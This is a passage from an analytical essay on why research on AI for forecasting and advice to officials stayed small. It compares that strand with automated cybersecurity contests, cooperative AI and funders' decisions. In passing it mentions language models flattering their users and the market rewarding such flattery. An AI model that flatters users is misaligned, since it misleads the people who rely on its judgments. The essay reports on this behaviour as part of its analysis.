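Cybersecurity is the closest comparison because it was the other problem listed under systemic safety. Hendrycks and his co-author had given cybersecurity the same ratings as epistemics, except for a higher tractability score.

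DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023. Teams had two years to build systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew which flaws the systems should find. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to produce an input that triggered it. A repair counted if the input no longer caused the failure and the program still worked.

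At the semi-final of DARPA's contest in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15. At the final a year later, they found 54 and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average. The top three teams won a total of $8.5 million, nearly fourteen times what Autocast's organisers had offered. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supported the contest, and DARPA required the finalists to release their systems for public use.

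Companies were working on the same problem. Google said in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Earlier that year, an automated system from the start-up XBOW reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a site where companies pay people who report flaws in their software. XBOW raised $75 million around the same time. Its customers know what a break-in would cost them, and they can check a reported flaw in minutes.

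Cybersecurity had a score, paying customers, a government sponsor and users whom researchers could reach by sending a fix to a program's maintainers. Because these things changed together, its success doesn't show which of them mattered most. But neither its place under systemic safety nor its middling rating for importance prevented that success.

It also counts against the idea that fear of side effects decides where researchers go. In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author wanted research on detectors rather than on automated penetration testers, which break into systems to find their weaknesses. They also recorded the view that the area would do good only if funders strongly discouraged work on attack capabilities. The area still grew largely in the direction they had warned against. XBOW sells automated penetration testing, and in DARPA's contest the input that proves a flaw is also the beginning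 of an attack.

The 2021 agenda probably contributed little to this growth. DARPA had already run a contest for automated hacking and repair in 2016, and it had its own reasons to want safer software.

### What a foundation did for cooperative AI

Cooperative AI had no such customers. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned it only as an area that might emerge, citing a 2020 research agenda by Allan Dafoe and others. In 2022, cooperative AI got the lowest possible score for tractability.

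By then the field had its own institution, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a philanthropic organisation. It has since made research grants, run summer schools and supported doctoral students. In early 2025 it published a long report on the risks that arise when many advanced AI systems interact.

The foundation also helped give the field tasks that could be scored by supporting a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Competitors trained agents for games that mix shared and conflicting interests, and the organisers tested the agents with partners they had never met. The 2024 contest did the same with language models that negotiate and make deals in written scenarios.

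Cooperative AI grew while depending on a single funder, which doesn't fit the idea that dependence on a few funders kept the epistemics strand small. Cooperative AI also had a funding commitment large enough to last for years and staff whose only job was to build the field. Epistemics had nothing comparable in 2021. The nearest equivalents came later and were either short programmes, such as the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship, or parts of larger organisations.

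The history also shows that a field can grow despite a low tractability rating. But it is hard to say how much research the foundation caused, because language models made experiments with interacting agents much easier during the same years. No published count shows whether cooperative AI is now larger than the epistemics strand.

### What the largest funder said

Coefficient Giving gave the most detailed public reasoning of any funder in its *Request for Proposals* for work on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026. It planned to spend $8–10 million on projects of $100,000 to $1 million each. Its reason was similar to the 2021 agenda's. It expected officials and executives to face many high-stakes decisions about AI, possibly under severe time pressure, and to make significant mistakes.

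The sum was large for the subject, at four to five times the average per area in the organisation's earlier call for technical safety research. The comparison slightly overstates the strand's funding, because the money for sound reasoning also covered work such as measuring how often models flatter their users. But a shortage of money can hardly explain why few people worked on the problem while this call was open.

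Coefficient Giving, a funder with an obvious interest in AI risk, also went ahead despite the concern about capability externalities. It said it had seriously considered whether the projects might speed up AI in general, for instance by producing useful training data or encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. It judged that the net effect was more likely to be positive, because the sum was modest and the projects would mostly build on existing models without changing them. It also thought the tools would make models more transparent and better calibrated.

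The pattern of research also fits this fear badly. Forecasting overlaps more with general ability than the advisory half of the strand does, so a cautious researcher should have preferred advisory work. For example, an experiment on how to present a probability to a minister doesn't make any model more capable. Yet only forecasting grew. The fear may still have affected people who chose their projects for safety reasons, since Zou and colleagues advised them to stop if the externalities proved unavoidable. No researcher is known to have announced leaving for that reason.

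Funding became less certain soon after the call closed. On 25 February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced, without giving a reason, that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, which ran the call. It would still review the proposals but expected to support fewer than planned. It says the fund has been inactive since 30 March, although important forecasting grants continue through other funds, including one for the transition to advanced AI. Its call for courses, fellowships and conferences also still listed "AI for epistemics" and forecasting among its interests when CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, advertised it on 19 March (*Coefficient Giving*, 2026).

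Some people had been urging funders to stop. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that its readers became enamoured with forecasting and prediction markets, which have not proved very useful. Its author, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, notes that he would gain status if people thought forecasting mattered. He thinks funders should start with a problem and look for what would solve it, rather than start with forecasts and ask how they could improve decisions. There is no evidence that the post influenced the closure.

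The post fairly criticizes projects that make forecasts slightly more accurate, since small corrections rarely change a decision. The criticism is weaker against the 2021 proposal, which did start with a problem, that leaders misread each other in a crisis. But the agenda lacked evidence that officials wanted the tools.

The rest of safety research has become less dependent on any one funder. According to *Closing the LTFF*, which explains why the Long-Term Future Fund is shutting down, few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began in 2017. Several organisations have since set up large programmes for technical safety, policy and training, so a researcher whose monitoring project is turned down can apply elsewhere more easily than one who wants to study advice to ministers.

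Forecasting has a few other supporters. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the new fund will concentrate on technical safety and governance, and lists forecasting among the fields that support them. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* asks for automated forecasting systems, but it groups them with AI research assistants and focuses on predicting technological change. Neither looks like a dedicated source of money for the advisory half.

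The closure came more than four years after the agenda, so it can't explain why so little happened before 2026, though it may explain some of what happens next.

### Officials whom researchers could not reach

An ML researcher who wants to test an advisory tool on its intended users needs access to ministers, commanders or their staff, who are few and busy, and much of what they know is secret. From the start, Hendrycks and colleagues kept to projects that technical ML researchers could carry out, and none of those they suggested for this problem involved working with a government.

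Coefficient Giving gave extra credit to teams that had worked with high-stakes decision-makers or could prove that such people wanted the project, but it did not strictly require this. It apparently didn't expect many applicants to have such contacts. It also expected only a minority of projects to deal directly with global catastrophic risks.

Its description of useful forecasts also shows why contact with users matters. An official can act on a forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax, but not usually on a candidate's chance of winning an election. Researchers have to know what an official is deciding to tell which forecasts would change the decision. Coefficient Giving therefore asked for tools that break vague questions into ones whose answers can later be checked, and for benchmarks that measure how relevant forecasts are. It considered accuracy already well covered and would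 support another accuracy test only if the applicant made a strong case.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also observed that a good record of accuracy is often not enough to convince a decision-maker. Officials want to know the reasoning behind a forecast, so the agenda proposed automated explanations suited to readers with different backgrounds. An ML researcher could build such a system without meeting an official, but could only guess whether it worked.

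Consistent with this explanation, work has gone ahead where users were easier to reach. Forecasters answer public questions, and trials of chatbots and AI mediators recruit volunteers or managers. The few organisations that work with governments, such as RAND and the start-up Mantic, are outside academic ML. In cybersecurity, users were easy to reach because anyone can propose a fix to open-source software.

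Access alone might not have been enough, because a team inside a foreign ministry would still have had to decide what counts as better advice. But the team could at least have asked officials which questions they had failed to consider, which would have been a first step toward measuring the quality of advice.

### Work that other fields took over

Industry has clearly taken up forecasting, since hedge funds and start-ups now build many of the leading systems. It is less clear whether their presence kept safety researchers out. *AI for societal decision making*, the forum post announcing Qureshi's article for 80,000 Hours, lists as a possible pitfall that somebody would have built the same tools anyway. Qureshi also warns that the area is not mature, that nobody is sure which work will be useful, and that some of it could do harm. She still recommends it for suitable people, but 80,000 Hours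 adds that readers might do more good on one of its top-priority problems, so a reader who followed this advice literally would probably work on something else.

Coefficient Giving dealt with the same problem by trying to support work that companies would neglect. It expected developers to fix gross errors, such as invented court cases, because customers would complain. It was less confident that they would fix subtle bias, and it thought the market would reward flattery, since people like it. This reasoning counts against prioritising forecasting accuracy, yet the organisation expected to support more projects on forecasting than on sound reasoning because it had a clearer idea of what it wanted from forecasting work.

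Political scientists studied this subject before ML researchers did. Philip Tetlock and others had been running forecasting tournaments since the 1980s, and RAND and Good Judgment continued this work with human forecasters. Political scientists who study whether officials are overconfident, as Friedman did, are working on the 2021 agenda's problem, but they don't need to call it AI safety.

Specialists in human-computer interaction have done the most work on decision support. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a review in *Nature Human Behaviour* that pooled 106 experiments from a period of three and a half years. Each experiment compared people working alone, an AI working alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks where people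 chose between given options. The review covers many more trials than the handful on forecasting with chatbots, but its subjects mostly judged things like medical images, loan applicants or fake reviews, and almost none were the 2021 agenda's intended users.

These experiments also limit what the missing score can explain. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers could already study decisions by running controlled trials. ML researchers did not usually work this way, and a trial with 290 people in each group is a poor fit for conferences that expect new results every few months. The missing score therefore helps explain who did the work as well as how much was done.

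Industry also took up work on robustness and monitoring, since AI companies build most of the safeguards on their own models. But those companies call the work safety, and surveys of the field count it. A hedge fund that improves a forecasting system has no reason to call that work safety.

### How well each explanation is supported

The explanation that other fields absorbed the work has the most direct support, because anyone can see who builds the forecasting systems and runs the decision-support trials. It explains why so little of this work counts as AI safety, but not why almost nobody in any field has tested AI advice on political leaders.

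Lack of access to officials best explains that narrower gap, followed closely by the lack of a score. Access ranks slightly higher because transparency research attracted many people without a score, and because experiments on decisions became common once doctors or volunteers could serve as participants. The two explanations are hard to separate because the officials who could use an advisory tool are also the people who could say whether it helped. A public benchmark of crisis advice, with past cases and experts' ratings of which considerations mattered, would help. If ML researchers took it up within a year or two, as they did with other benchmarks, the missing score would be the better explanation. If they ignored it, or improved their scores on it without any ministry taking an interest, access would look even more important.

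Dependence on a few funders ranks fourth among the explanations. It is consistent with the prize competition fading away and the fund closing, but Coefficient Giving offered more money than the strand's size would suggest, and organisers complained of a shortage of projects, not funds. Coefficient Giving's review of the final proposals could change this ranking. If it turned down many strong projects for lack of money, the dependence was more serious than it seems. If few applicants could show that any decision-maker wanted their tool, the access explanation would be stronger.

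Fear of capability externalities ranks fifth among the explanations, on the available evidence. The best way to check this ranking would be to ask safety researchers who considered working on forecasting why they chose something else. The Center for AI Safety could also publish the topics of the entries to SafeBench, whose rules required a clear separation between safety and capabilities. Many rejected forecasting entries would suggest that the fear had more influence than anyone has said in public.

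The proposers' modest rating of the strand's importance is the explanation with the least support. Robustness was already large when they rated it, so the rating can't have caused its size. Despite the proposers' ratings, cybersecurity grew and they themselves spent several years on forecasting. The ratings could matter more if students chose their topics from the 2022 table. The organisers of the ML Safety course could ask them whether they did.
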